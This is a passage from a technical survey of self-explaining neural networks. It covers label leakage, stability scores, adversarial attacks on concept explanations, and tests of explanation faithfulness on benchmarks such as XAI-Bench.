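The entropies are given as percentages, so their units have to be inferred. They must be bits or shares of the maximum, which are the same for two classes, because the maximum in natural-logarithm units is only 0.69. An entropy of 0.77 bits corresponds to a split of about 78/22, and 0.72 bits to one of 80/20. Knowing only which entry the network had selected, and always guessing the more common outcome for that entry, would therefore give the right answer 78% to 80% of the time. The full network was right 81.5% of the time, a difference of between two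 and six of the 142 test clusters.

So the reported entropies don't show that the survey answers contributed much to the predictions. Whether they show leakage depends on which outcome was more common for each entry, which the paper doesn't report. If most clusters under one entry were poor and most under the other were not, the choice of entry was nearly enough to predict the outcome. If the same outcome was more common under both, the choice revealed little, but then always guessing that outcome would have done almost as well as the network.

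Neither reading fits the other results. The network chooses the entry from the satellite images, so in the first case the images alone should predict poverty correctly nearly 80% of the time. Logistic regression on those images was right 62.5% of the time. A more flexible network might do better, though probably not by that much with 500 training clusters. In the second case, always guessing the same class would have beaten both that regression and the one on the survey answers, which was right 75.7% of the time. The entropies are approximate and may be inaccurate. A count of poor and non-poor clusters under each entry would show which reading, if either, is correct.

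The final paper has better evidence for the MNIST digits and the film reviews. In it, Al-Shedivat and colleagues estimated how much the error falls when the network uses attributes as well as context, rather than context alone. Even without the entropy term, the explanations removed at least 10–20% of the error on MNIST and 40–60% on the reviews.

The network with pixel features misclassified 0.76% of the MNIST test images, so these percentages imply that the context alone would have misclassified roughly 0.84% to 0.95%. The explanations corrected perhaps 8 to 19 images out of 10,000, and the generator network could have decided nearly all the others by itself. For the reviews, the error with topics was about 6.2%, which implies roughly 10% to 16% from the text alone. The explanations made a real difference there, although the generator network could still have decided most reviews without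 them.

### Networks that choose which features to show

The same failure is easier to see in networks that explain a prediction by selecting a few input features. A selector network picks the features after reading the whole input, and a predictor network predicts the answer from those features alone. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) studied designs that train the two together, including L2X and INVASE.

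In their most striking example, L2X classified 96.0% of MNIST digits correctly using a single pixel per image. One pixel's value isn't enough to identify a digit. But with 784 pixels and only ten digits, the selector can recognize the digit itself and choose a pixel whose position stands for it. The predictor learns this code during training. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution under such an objective selects at most one feature.

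They also found that these designs leave out features that only determine which other features matter. One of their medical examples is troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. If the level is abnormal, a doctor may need to judge the risk from heart imaging, while if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can use the troponin level to choose which scan to show without ever showing the level itself. The district in the loan example is the same kind of feature, because it changed the coefficient of debt without appearing in the table.

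To detect the code, Jethani and colleagues built EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on random subsets of the features, where each feature has a 50% chance of inclusion. The selector's choices play no part in this training, so if EVAL-X can't predict the label from the features the selector picks, those features were not the real evidence. REAL-X prevents the problem by training the selector with a predictor of this kind. The two can't develop a shared code, because the predictor learns only from random subsets. BASE-X is a control that shares REAL-X's other technical details but trains the selector and predictor together.

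| MNIST accuracy (%) | Own predictor | EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

The 11.4% figure is about what guessing would give. It slightly overstates the problem, because EVAL-X trained on subsets of around 392 pixels and had almost never seen an image with only one pixel. The comparison between BASE-X and REAL-X is more informative, since the change in training raised EVAL-X accuracy by 30 points.

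On artificial data in which one feature decided which others mattered, REAL-X selected that feature in every case, while the other three methods selected it in 24% to 62% of cases. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' selections on 50 chest X-rays by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

EVAL-X tests whether the features shown are evidence for the answer, but not whether the model used them. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes text explanations built from only the predicted label, by picking words that often occur with that label. EVAL-X failed to flag these explanations at any length from 10 to 100 tokens, because such words do help to predict the label.

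Jethani and colleagues point out that a network that outputs the parameters of a linear model can encode the answer in them in the same way. Their remedy doesn't carry over directly, because the predictor in a selector design is a separate network that can train on its own, while in a contextual explanation network the generated formula is the predictor.

### Concept scores that carry more than the concept

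Leakage can also occur through the features. In concept bottleneck models, which compute the answer from human-named concepts, the concept scores are usually decimals rather than yes or no. Suppose the bank's network scores the concept "has a steady job" at 0.93 for applicants who will repay and 0.91 for those who won't. If all of them have steady jobs, every score correctly rounds to 1. But a formula with a coefficient of 500 and an offset of −460 gives the first group a score of 5 and the second −5. The decision then depends only on the second decimal, though the explanation attributes it to having a steady job.

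*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) traces the study of this problem to two 2021 papers, Margeloiu et al. and Mahinpei et al. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young", which raises its score for "male". Such leaks don't lower accuracy, so ordinary testing misses them.

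One remedy is to round every concept score to 0 or 1 before computing the answer, as hard concept bottleneck models do. In the bank example, both groups would then get a 1 and the leak would be gone. The network can still output a wrong 0 or 1 because it helps the prediction, but at least that shows up as a mistake about the concept.

Information can also bypass the concepts when the final predictor receives another representation of the input alongside them. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats such bypasses as a direct path for leakage. By that standard, every self-explaining neural network has such a path, because its coefficients are an almost unrestricted function of the whole input. Rounding the concepts would not close it.

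### Measures from 2025 and 2026

Recent measures compare what the predicted concepts reveal with what the true ones would. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* uses the simplest, which trains two linear classifiers to predict the label, one from the true concept values and one from the predicted scores. The comparison is repeated with one concept, then two, and so on up to the full list, and the measure averages how much better the classifier using predicted scores does. A result near 1 means heavy leakage. Negative differences count as zero, so the measure could miss a leak if inaccurate concept scores cancel the advantage the leak brings.

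Other measures use mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) estimate how much information concept representations encode beyond the concepts themselves. Their measure tracked the leakage they had built into artificial data, but its stability depended on the classifier used for the estimate. They leave applying it to real-world data to future work.

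*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports two measures of leakage for four designs. Concept-task leakage is how much more information a predicted concept carries about the label than the concept's true value does. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other.

| Design | Concept-task | Interconcept |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model (CBM) | 0.0523 | 0.0124 |
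| Concept embedding model (CEM) | 0.0982 | 0.0240 |
| Probabilistic version (ProbCBM) | 0.1084 | 0.0414 |
| Energy-based version (ECBM) | 0.0017 | 0.0000 |

The energy-based version looks nearly perfect only because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so no information needs to leak through them. The figures also come from one training run per design, so the small gap between the second and third rows may be due to chance.

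None of these measures works for the concepts that a self-explaining neural network learns, because they all need the true value of each concept and learnt concepts have no true values to compare with. A concept that responds only to sevens reveals the answer, but these measures cannot detect this.

### Shuffling the attributes

Leakage through the coefficients is much easier to test for, and the test needs no new training:

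1. Run the trained network on the test cases and save the model that it generates for each.
2. Shuffle the attributes, so that each generated model receives the attributes of some other case.
3. Compare the new predictions with the original labels, and repeat with several random shuffles.

If accuracy barely falls, the generated models determined the answers without the attributes. The leaking bank would lose no accuracy. The test also works on a mesomorphic network if each row keeps its coefficients and intercept but gets another row's features. It would detect the collapsed network that Hammer and colleagues found, because its coefficients were so close to zero that another row's features would hardly change the prediction.

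Accuracy after shuffling should be compared with the accuracy of a constant guess, because if 90% of applicants repay, a network can stay near 90% just by approving almost everyone. Another useful test is how well one can guess the label from the generated model alone. The two tests can disagree, as three idealized networks show. Each network always predicts correctly, and half of all applicants repay.

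| | After shuffling | Guessing from the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Each formula gives everyone the same answer | 100% | 100% |
| Each formula serves a mixed district and separates its applicants | 50% | 50% |
| Each formula could separate all applicants, but serves a district with only one outcome | 50% | 100% |

Of the first two networks, only the first leaks. In the third, the district is enough to predict the answer, but the formulas would still judge any applicant correctly. Al-Shedivat and colleagues write that high accuracy with low entropy implies spurious explanations, but this network has both and its explanations are sound. Shuffling is therefore the more direct test of whether the predictions depend on the attributes.

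A large fall in accuracy is harder to interpret when context and attributes come from the same source. Pairing one film review's formula with another review's words produces combinations absent from the training data, which may account for part of the fall. Swapping attributes only between cases with similar contexts reduces this problem, but it then tests whether the attributes add anything to the context. Shuffling also can't detect leakage through learnt concepts. If a concept is just the digit's identity, swapping it between images ruins the predictions, so the network appears to pass.

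The test would be quick and fairly easy to interpret for the poverty study, because the images and the survey are separate sources. If accuracy stayed near 80% when each cluster's formula was applied to another cluster's survey answers, the predictions would depend almost entirely on the satellite images.

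## Checking that similar inputs get similar explanations

A model can pass the shuffling test and still give very different explanations for two nearly identical applicants. Suppose income seems to decide one case and debt the other, though the second applicant earns only ten dollars more. A loan officer would learn little from either explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore required explanations to be stable and proposed a score to measure stability.

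### The stability score

The score for a case x is the largest ratio that a search can find among its neighbours:

L̂(x) = max ‖θ(x) − θ(x′)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε

The numerator is the change in the coefficients, the denominator is the change in the concepts h(x), and ε sets the size of the neighbourhood. When the features are the raw inputs, h(x) is x. A lower score means a more stable explanation. Ordinary regression scores zero because its coefficients never change.

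A low score doesn't show that the coefficients are right. The bank model with an income coefficient of 2.0 − 0.3x_1 scores only 0.3 for every applicant, but that coefficient misstates the effect of a raise.

The neighbourhood may also contain impossible cases, such as a defendant with half a prior conviction. For data like these, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola search only the real cases in a sample X:

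N_ε(x) = {x′ in X : ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε}

This version is easy to compute, since it only compares pairs of cases. But it is weaker, because the sample may contain no neighbour with a very different explanation.

### Is the comparison with LIME and SHAP fair?

In a self-explaining network, the ratio is differentiable with respect to the inputs, so gradients can guide the search for a nearby input that makes it large. LIME and SHAP don't provide these gradients. For them and the other post-hoc methods, the researchers used Bayesian optimization, which chooses each trial point based on earlier results. They ran 40 trials per case for LIME, because it is slow, and 200 for the other methods.

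Any search can miss the true maximum, and 40 trials are very few for an image with 784 pixels. The scores for LIME and SHAP are probably too low, which makes these methods look more stable than they are. The self-explaining network scored better even though the unequal search favored LIME and SHAP, which strengthens the result.

Other differences favour the self-explaining network. LIME and SHAP each used 100 random samples per explanation, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. If chance alone changes an explanation by 0.1 and the two inputs are 0.01 apart, the ratio is 10. The scores also depend on units. Subhash, Chen and colleagues point out in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) that scores of this kind are hard to compare between methods whose explanations have different ranges. When the concepts are learnt, the network's score also divides by a distance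 between concepts, while LIME's divides by a distance between pixels.

The methods also explained different models. On MNIST, the post-hoc methods explained an ordinary convolutional network that was not trained for stability. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) trained versions of the same four-layer network with a strong limit, a weak limit or no limit on how fast the output could change, and found that post-hoc explanations were most stable for the strongly limited network. Applying LIME to the self-explaining network would have separated the effect of the explanation method from the effect of the model.

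### Results from 2018

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used this score to measure the trade-off between stability and accuracy on COMPAS and the breast cancer data, where a moderate gradient penalty often improved both. Across datasets, including several from the UCI repository, the self-explaining network was consistently and substantially more stable than every post-hoc method. The paper shows these scores in charts but gives no table of values.

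When the researchers added a little random noise to an MNIST digit, the predicted probability changed by at most 0.0001, but the post-hoc explanations changed visibly. Without its penalty, the self-explaining network also gave slightly altered copies of one digit very different and sometimes contradictory coefficients. A penalty weight of 0.0002 made the coefficients much more alike. Even much stronger penalties reduced accuracy only a little in these tests, though they reduced it more in the Amsterdam re-implementation.

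One COMPAS example compares two defendants whose records differ only in the variable for race. The network trained with the penalty gave them more consistent explanations than the network trained without it.

Race can still affect the prediction when both defendants get the same explanation. Suppose race is coded 0 or 1 and has a coefficient of 0.9 for both defendants. Their coefficients are identical, so the stability score for the pair is zero, but their logits differ by 0.9, which is enough to raise a probability from 50% to 71%. The reader has to look at the coefficient of race itself, and also at whether the model weighs prior convictions differently for the two defendants. If it does, a stable explanation would hide that important difference.

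### An attack on the concepts

The score measures changes in the coefficients, but an explanation also contains the concept values. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash, 2019) showed that someone could change those values without changing the prediction.

They used the original researchers' code to train a self-explaining network with 12 concepts on handwritten digits. Starting from an image x with label y and a target image x_t of another digit, they searched for an altered image x* that made this sum small:

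‖h(x*) − h(x_t)‖ + λ · L_y(f(x*), y)

The first term pulls the concept values towards those of the target. The second is the prediction error, which keeps the network's answer the same. No pixel could change by more than 0.3, a common limit for MNIST but a large one if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

In Zheng and colleagues' main example, the altered 9 still looked like a 9 and the network still classified it as one, but its concept values had moved close to those of a 2. The coefficients hardly changed. Zheng and colleagues had expected them to change as if the input were a 2, and they left explaining why this didn't happen to future work.

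The attack also worked across the test set. It typically moved an image's concept values closer to those of an image of a different digit than they had originally been to those of the nearest image of the same digit.

Label leakage may explain why the coefficients stayed stable. The generator network receives the image separately from the concept encoder, and its coefficients for a 9 still produced the answer "9" when the concept values resembled those of a 2. This is close to an accidental shuffling test, and the network did badly on it. The evidence is only suggestive, because the search was designed to find alterations that preserved the prediction.

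### A prototype network with a perfect score

Zheng and colleagues attacked a second design, PrototypeDL, whose features are the distances from the input to 15 learnt prototypes. Its coefficients are the same for every image, so its stability score is always zero, the best possible value.

The network classified both versions of one image of a 2 correctly, but the distances to the nearest prototypes of two digits changed between versions.

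| | Nearest prototype of a 2 | Nearest prototype of a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.23 | 1.10 |
| Altered image | 1.12 | 0.94 |

A reader would conclude that the network called the altered image a 2 because it looked like a 0. The arithmetic is still correct, since the network adds up all 15 weighted distances, including the one to the nearest prototype. But most people would read the explanation by looking for the closest match, which was misleading after the attack. Over the whole test set, altered images were about as far from the prototypes of their own digit as from those of the nearest wrong digit.

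In *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues found the same weakness in ProtoPNet, which compares patches of a photograph with patches of training images. They changed pixels by at most 8/255 of their range, too little for a person to notice. After this change to one photograph, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to the stomach of the bird pictured, but still named the species correctly.

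In their other experiment, which involved no attacker, they compressed the training photographs of half the bird species as low-quality JPEGs. When they showed the trained network uncompressed photographs of those species, the similarity scores dropped sharply, although the pictures looked much the same to a person. The network had learned to rely on compression artefacts, and its explanations did not show this.

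### Why the stability score misses the attack

The stability score divides the change in the coefficients by the change in the concepts, so the more an attack distorts the concepts, the more stable the explanation appears. If an ordinary neighbour changes both by 0.1, the ratio is 1. If an attacked image changes the coefficients by 0.1 and the concepts by 5, the ratio is 0.02, and a search for the highest ratio will pass over that image.

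Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola define an explanation as pairs of concepts and coefficients, but in their score only the coefficients count as the explanation. The score also depends on the scale of each concept. If we multiply every learnt concept by 10 and divide every coefficient by 10, the predictions and contributions stay the same, but the score falls by a factor of 100.

Dividing the change in the contributions θ_i(x)h_i(x) by the change in the raw input would avoid both problems. Contributions have no arbitrary unit, and a large shift in the concepts would usually change them. In PrototypeDL, for instance, the coefficients are fixed, so any change in the distances changes the contributions.

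Subhash and colleagues describe a measure from 2022, representation stability, that divides the change in the explanation by the change in the model's hidden values. It suits checking whether a post-hoc method follows what happens inside a model. The loan officer sees only the applicant and the explanation, so the distance between applicants matters more to the officer.

### Bounding the concept encoder

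Zheng and colleagues proposed two repairs. One is to limit how fast the concepts can change with the input:

‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ K · ‖x − x′‖

Together with condition P3, which limits the change in the coefficients to L times the change in the concepts, this would keep the change in the coefficients within L · K times the change in the input. Both parts of the explanation, the concepts and the coefficients, would then be stable.

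The bound is meaningful only if the scale of the concepts is fixed. Otherwise, an encoder could satisfy it by dividing all its concepts by 10 while the generator network multiplies its coefficients by 10, which leaves the contributions as sensitive to small input changes as before.

*Exploring Siamese Networks for Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, a student project, added this repair to a variant of the design by penalizing sharp changes in the concept values. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) provides broader evidence, but from ordinary networks rather than self-explaining ones. It found that networks whose output can't change faster than their input have much more stable explanations than standard networks. This makes the repair plausible, but it doesn't show how much accuracy a concept encoder would lose under the same limit, or whether its concepts would be easier to read.

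### Adversarial training

The other proposed repair is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images. *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models* (Sinha, Huai and colleagues, 2022) tests it on concept bottleneck models, whose concepts people have named. The attacks removed concepts, added false ones or did both, while leaving the predicted class unchanged.

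For each training image, the defence searches for a nearly identical image on which the concept predictions are as wrong as possible, then trains the network to predict the concepts correctly on that image too. The full version trains only the concepts for the first half of the run and the whole model afterwards. The table shows the percentage of targeted concepts that the attack removed.

| | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
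|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and classes trained together | 67 | 66 | 62 |
| Concepts trained first, then fixed | 44 | 56 | 54 |
| Full defence | 18 | 23 | 1 |

For X-rays, where the concepts are numbers, a concept counts as "removed" if its value changed by more than a set amount. The defence helped less against false concepts on the bird photographs. Attackers could still add false concepts equal to 23% of the number the image originally had, compared with 31% when the model was trained on the same schedule without the defence.

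These results are encouraging, but they don't transfer directly to self-explaining networks. The defence needs the correct value of every concept, and learnt concepts have no correct values. A designer could instead require the encoder to give the attacked image the same concept values as the original, but the encoder can do this by making its concepts nearly constant. Self-explaining networks also train their concepts and predictions together, which was the easiest arrangement to attack in this study. Sinha and colleagues suspect that joint training ties the concepts to the classes through accidental correlations.

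Adversarial training also has drawbacks. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it made ProtoPNet more robust but less accurate. In *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, Chen, Guo and colleagues object that it requires a lot of computation and may start an arms race with attackers. They also argue that the usual measures of distance between explanations don't match the differences people notice, so they measure whether the most important features stay the same.

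*Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) aims instead to keep the final answer right even when attacks change the predicted concepts. That is useful for accuracy, but Zheng and colleagues deliberately produced this same result, a correct answer with wrong concepts. For the explanation, it would be safer if the answer changed too, because someone might then notice the attack.

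In September 2026, Zhang, Hu and colleagues, in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, tested whether named concepts make predictions more or less robust, because earlier studies had disagreed. They compared an ordinary network with a concept bottleneck model built on the same image network, using artificial images that they could alter smoothly or by switching named concepts on and off. On birds, the bottleneck model changed its prediction more often at every strength of alteration, but only the difference for five switched concepts remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On a simpler dataset with ten categories, both models almost never changed their predictions. They conclude that a concept layer changes where a model is sensitive and doesn't reliably make it more robust.

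The predictions of self-explaining networks aren't especially robust either. In *SENNs and Adversarial Robustness*, Pepe, D'Antonio and Dimitrov (2025) found that the networks tolerated slight random noise but lost much of their accuracy under targeted changes.

### When a faithful explanation has to change

People naturally assume that an explanation also applies to similar cases, and this assumption is safer when the explanation is stable. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) makes this precise for explanations that consist of slopes. If a bank knows only that the slope for income is 0.8 per $1,000 at exactly $4,000, the score at $4,100 could be almost anything. If the bank also knows that the slope changes by at most 0.1 per $1,000 between $4,000 and $5,000, then a raise to $5,000 must add between 0.75 and 0.85 to the score.

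Some models change abruptly between similar inputs, and a faithful explanation of such a model must change abruptly too. For example, the exact slopes of max(x_1, x_2) are (1, 0) at (3.01, 3) and (0, 1) at (3, 3.01), which gives this pair of inputs a stability score of 100.

Smooth functions can also require explanations that change between similar inputs. For the test function y = 1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 used by Hammer and colleagues, the correct coefficients have a stability score of exactly 1 everywhere. A collapsed network that predicts only through its intercept gets the best possible score, 0, so ranking by stability alone would place its useless explanation above the correct one.

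For this reason, Subhash and colleagues recommend limiting how much faithfulness explanations may lose, then making them as stable as possible within that limit. Without the limit, a strict bound on stability would suppress changes in the explanation even where a small change in the input alters the decision. An applicant just below the bank's threshold needs to see how the explanation changes when the decision does.

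*Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness* (Tan and Tian, 2023) proves that the stability of an explanation depends on the stability of the model. If the model is stable, its explanations are stable without becoming less faithful. If the model is unstable, smoothing makes its explanations more stable but can make them less faithful. The paper proves this trade-off for SmoothGrad, which averages a model's slopes over many noisy copies of the input.

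How much smoothing reduces an explanation's faithfulness depends on which input changes the reader cares about. Averaging the slopes of max(x_1, x_2) over a wide area around either of the two points above gives about 0.5 for each input, which is wrong for a tiny change at either point. But for the rippled line x + 0.1·sin(100x), the average slope is close to 1, which describes any realistic change far better than the exact slope does. This fits Subhash and colleagues' observation that smoothing can sometimes make explanations both more stable and more faithful.

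*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help to uncover faithful ones, because findings that hold across several interpretations are more likely to reflect how the model works. This is reasonable when the interpretation methods can make different mistakes, but if they all smooth away the same abrupt change in the model's behavior, their agreement is only weak evidence that the explanations are faithful.

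A better test compares changes in the explanation with changes in the model's behaviour. *There is More to Attention* (2025) uses such a measure, local surrogate stability, alongside the 2018 score. The measure gives better scores to explanations that change only when the model's output does.

Sparse autoencoders are separate networks that translate a language model's internal activity into a list of concepts. These lists can change in ways that this test should penalize. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap between the original and new lists by roughly 30%. Under deliberate attacks, the lists changed while the language model's activity still carried largely the same meaning, so the problem in that case was mainly in the autoencoder's translation.

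The altered 9 is different because a self-explaining network predicts from its concepts. The network computed "9" from concept values resembling those of a 2, and the explanation showed those values correctly. A more stable post-hoc explanation might have reassured the reader, but it would have hidden a weakness in the model.

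## Testing whether the explanations are faithful

Stable explanations can still be wrong. To test faithfulness, an analyst has to compare the explanation with what the model does when its input changes. Some tests confirm only that the contributions add up to the score. Harder tests check whether the coefficients are local effects, and the hardest tests look for influences that the explanation omits.

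### Removing a feature

The most common test is to remove a feature and measure how far the prediction changes. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola recorded how much the probability of the predicted class fell after each removal, then correlated these drops with the relevance the explanation gave each feature. They tested LIME, SHAP and a self-explaining network on raw features from UCI datasets, and a network with learnt concepts on MNIST. The paper shows the correlations in charts but does not report their values.

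Nobody can cut a learnt concept out of an image, so the two researchers removed concepts by setting their coefficients to zero, which they considered more reliable than simulating removal by painting pixels black. But when a model adds up its contributions, setting θ_i(x) to zero must lower the score by exactly θ_i(x)h_i(x). In the loan table, setting the income coefficient to zero lowers the score from 0.4 to −2.8, a fall of 3.2, which is necessarily the same as the income contribution already in the table.

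The correlation can still be below 1 for reasons unrelated to faithfulness. The test measures drops in probability, which aren't proportional to the score, and a coefficient differs from a contribution whenever concept values vary.

A misleading network passes this test as easily as a good one, because the test shows only that the contributions add up to the score. In the bank example where the district alone determines the decision, setting a northern applicant's income coefficient to zero lowers the score by the full 6.0 shown, although income plays no real part in the decision.

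### Freezing the generator network or running it again

The test becomes informative if the analyst changes the feature in the input and runs the whole network again, so that the generator network recomputes the coefficients. Suppose a model computes f = x_1 · x_2 with the coefficients (x_2, 0). At the input (2, 3), the coefficients are (3, 0) and the score is 6. If we remove x_2 but freeze the coefficients, the score stays at 6, and x_2 looks irrelevant. If we instead set x_2 to 0 and run the network again, both coefficients become 0 and the score falls to 0.

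| | x_1 | x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the explanation | 6 | 0 |
| Drop with the coefficients frozen | 6 | 0 |
| Drop with the network run again | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 3 | 3 |

The last row shows the Shapley values, which SHAP is meant to estimate. A feature's Shapley value is its average effect on the output over all possible orders of adding the features. Here the product stays at 0 until both features are present, so each feature contributes 6 when it is added second and 0 when it is added first.

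The two drops of 6 add up to 12, twice the score, while the Shapley values add up to 6. Both results are valid because they measure different things when features interact. An analyst has to decide what the coefficients should mean before choosing a test. Under Kadra and colleagues' definition of impact, which holds the coefficients fixed, the explanation in the table is perfectly faithful.

Running the network again can still miss an error if the replacement value is zero. In the bank model, the income coefficient is 2.0 − 0.3x_1. Income contributes nothing when it is zero, whatever the coefficient, so replacing it with zero lowers the score by 3.2, matching the table. But at an income of $4,000 the coefficient is 0.8, which predicts that an increase to $5,000 will raise the score by 0.8, and the score instead falls by 0.7. Realistic replacement values are therefore much better than zeros.

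In a contextual explanation network whose generator network reads only the context, removing an attribute always has the same effect on the prediction, whether the explanation is frozen or the generator is re-run. Testing how much the context affects the prediction requires changing the context.

### Artificial data with known answers

With real data, nobody knows how much each feature should count, so Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, built XAI-Bench, a collection of artificial datasets. In the standard version, the features follow a joint normal distribution, and a parameter ρ sets the correlation between every pair. A chosen function then computes the outcome from the features. The linear function weights the features 0, 1, 2 and so on, the non-linear one sums functions such as the absolute value and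 cosine, and the piecewise constant one sums step functions.

Because the researchers know the distribution, they can properly remove a feature by replacing it with values drawn from the distribution and averaging the model's outputs. They can either preserve the correlations between features when drawing these values or ignore them. For example, suppose a model's score equals income, measured in standard deviations from the average. Debt has a correlation of 0.5 with income, and one applicant is 2 standard deviations above average on both. If the researchers preserve the correlation, the Shapley values are 1.5 for income and 0.5 for debt, although the model never uses debt. If they ignore it, the values are 2 and 0. Liu and colleagues recommend ignoring correlations when explaining why a model refused a loan.

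XAI-Bench has five metrics.

| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Correlation between the features' weights and the change in output when each one is removed |
| Shapley correlation | Correlation between the weights and the true Shapley values |
| Infidelity | Squared difference between the change that the weights predict and the actual change, after adding noise to the features (lower is better) |
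| Monotonicity | Whether features have effects in the order of their weights when added one by one |
| ROAR (remove and retrain) | How performance falls when the model is retrained without the top features |

These metrics avoid the circularity of the 2018 test because they run the model on altered inputs, but they are not equally useful. In one comparison, random weights scored 0.525 on monotonicity and the six real explanation methods scored between 0.517 and 0.562, so the metric hardly distinguished them from random weights. ROAR tests a retrained model rather than the one in use. If two columns carry nearly the same information and one is removed, the retrained model can use the one that remains, and a feature that the original model relied on will look unimportant.

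The faithfulness formula also correlates the size of each change in the prediction, which is never negative, with a signed weight. An accurate negative weight therefore lowers the correlation unless the analyst first takes the absolute values of the weights.

Infidelity comes closest to a test of local effects, as the bank model shows. At an income of 4, the coefficient of 0.8 predicts that a shift of 0.1 in income moves the score by 0.08 in the same direction. Instead, the score falls by 0.043 at 4.1 and rises by 0.037 at 3.9. The average squared error between the predicted and actual changes is 0.0144. Dividing this by the variance of the shifts, 0.01, gives 1.44. This is the square of 1.2, the gap between the coefficient of 0.8 and the true slope of −0.4. Hammer and colleagues introduced this division and call the result scaled infidelity.

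A trained model may not have learnt the function behind the data, which makes it harder to know the right explanation. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by pairing each artificial dataset with a perfectly accurate model, built by hand to show one particular behaviour.

### How the mesomorphic network scored

Kadra and colleagues tested the mesomorphic network on the linear, non-linear and piecewise constant data. For comparison, they used Kernel SHAP (a version of SHAP) and LIME to explain an ordinary network with the same backbone. The table gives the faithfulness of the explanations.

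| | Linear | Non-linear | Piecewise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mesomorphic network | 0.987 | 0.621 | 0.841 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.981 | 0.970 | 0.990 |
| LIME | 0.882 | 0.796 | 0.929 |
| Random weights | 0.004 | −0.079 | 0.091 |

The generated coefficients did very well on linear data, where one formula suits every row. Both post-hoc methods did better on the other two datasets, where the coefficients need to vary between rows. Kadra and colleagues call their explanations competitive because the network had the best result, or tied for it, in seven of 15 comparisons, as did Kernel SHAP, but that total doesn't show the network's weakness on those two datasets.

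Some of the gap may come from the metric. Suppose one term of the function is the cosine of a feature, and the feature is 0. The slope there is 0, so a correct local effect gives the feature no weight. But removing the feature lowers the term's average output from 1 to 0.61, so a sizeable weight would score better on the faithfulness metric. On infidelity, which suits local effects better, the mesomorphic network had the lowest error on both harder datasets, at 0.018 and 0.008, compared with 0.022 and 0.019 for Kernel SHAP.

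These figures are for uncorrelated features. When Kadra and colleagues increased the correlation in the linear data, all the leading methods, including their own, scored lower. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, LIME lost up to about 90% of its faithfulness when the features were almost perfectly correlated. Real applicant data has many correlated features, so a score from uncorrelated data probably overstates how faithful the explanations would be in practice.

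Kadra and colleagues also ran a removal test on census records, with features ranked by their average contribution. Removing capital gain, the mesomorphic network's top feature, reduced performance more than removing the top feature of most other rankings. SHAP ranked capital gain ninth. This result supports the network's ranking for the dataset as a whole, but its coefficients for individual rows could still be wrong.

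### What regularisation changed, and where the papers disagree

Hammer and colleagues used the benchmark again in June 2026 to test local fidelity regularisation, which trains each formula to predict the network's output at nearby points. They used four generator networks and ten random seeds. The table shows the results on the piecewise data, without and with the regulariser.

| Generator network | Scaled infidelity, without | With | Shapley correlation, without | With |
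|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabResNet | 3.95 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| Plain network | 4.47 | 3.45 | −0.13 | −0.02 |
| FT-Transformer | 19.11 | 3.61 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| NODE | 3.12 | 2.34 | −0.08 | 0.20 |

The TabResNet generator does very well compared with LIME and SHAP, which had scaled infidelities of 3.20 and 4.38 when explaining an ordinary TabResNet. But the other three generators still have errors of 2.3 or more after regularisation, so the choice of generator matters as much as the regulariser.

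The infidelity scores also overstate the success, because the regulariser optimises almost exactly what the metric measures. The metric is still useful for checking whether the effect of training carries over to new rows, but it isn't independent evidence that the explanations are good.

The Shapley correlation is better evidence because the training objective doesn't include it. With TabResNet, regularisation raised it from 0.34 to 0.81, about equal to LIME's 0.82. On the linear data, where the correct coefficients are the same for every row, regularisation raised the plain network's correlation from 0.23 to 0.88. On the non-linear data, however, regularisation left the correlation near zero for all four generators.

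That last result is hard to reconcile with the earlier paper. The next table compares the values that the two teams reported on the non-linear data for metrics with the same names.

| | Kadra and colleagues | Hammer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness of random weights | −0.079 | 0.56 |
| Shapley correlation of SHAP | 0.974 | 0.09 |
| Shapley correlation of the mesomorphic network | 0.741 | −0.03 |

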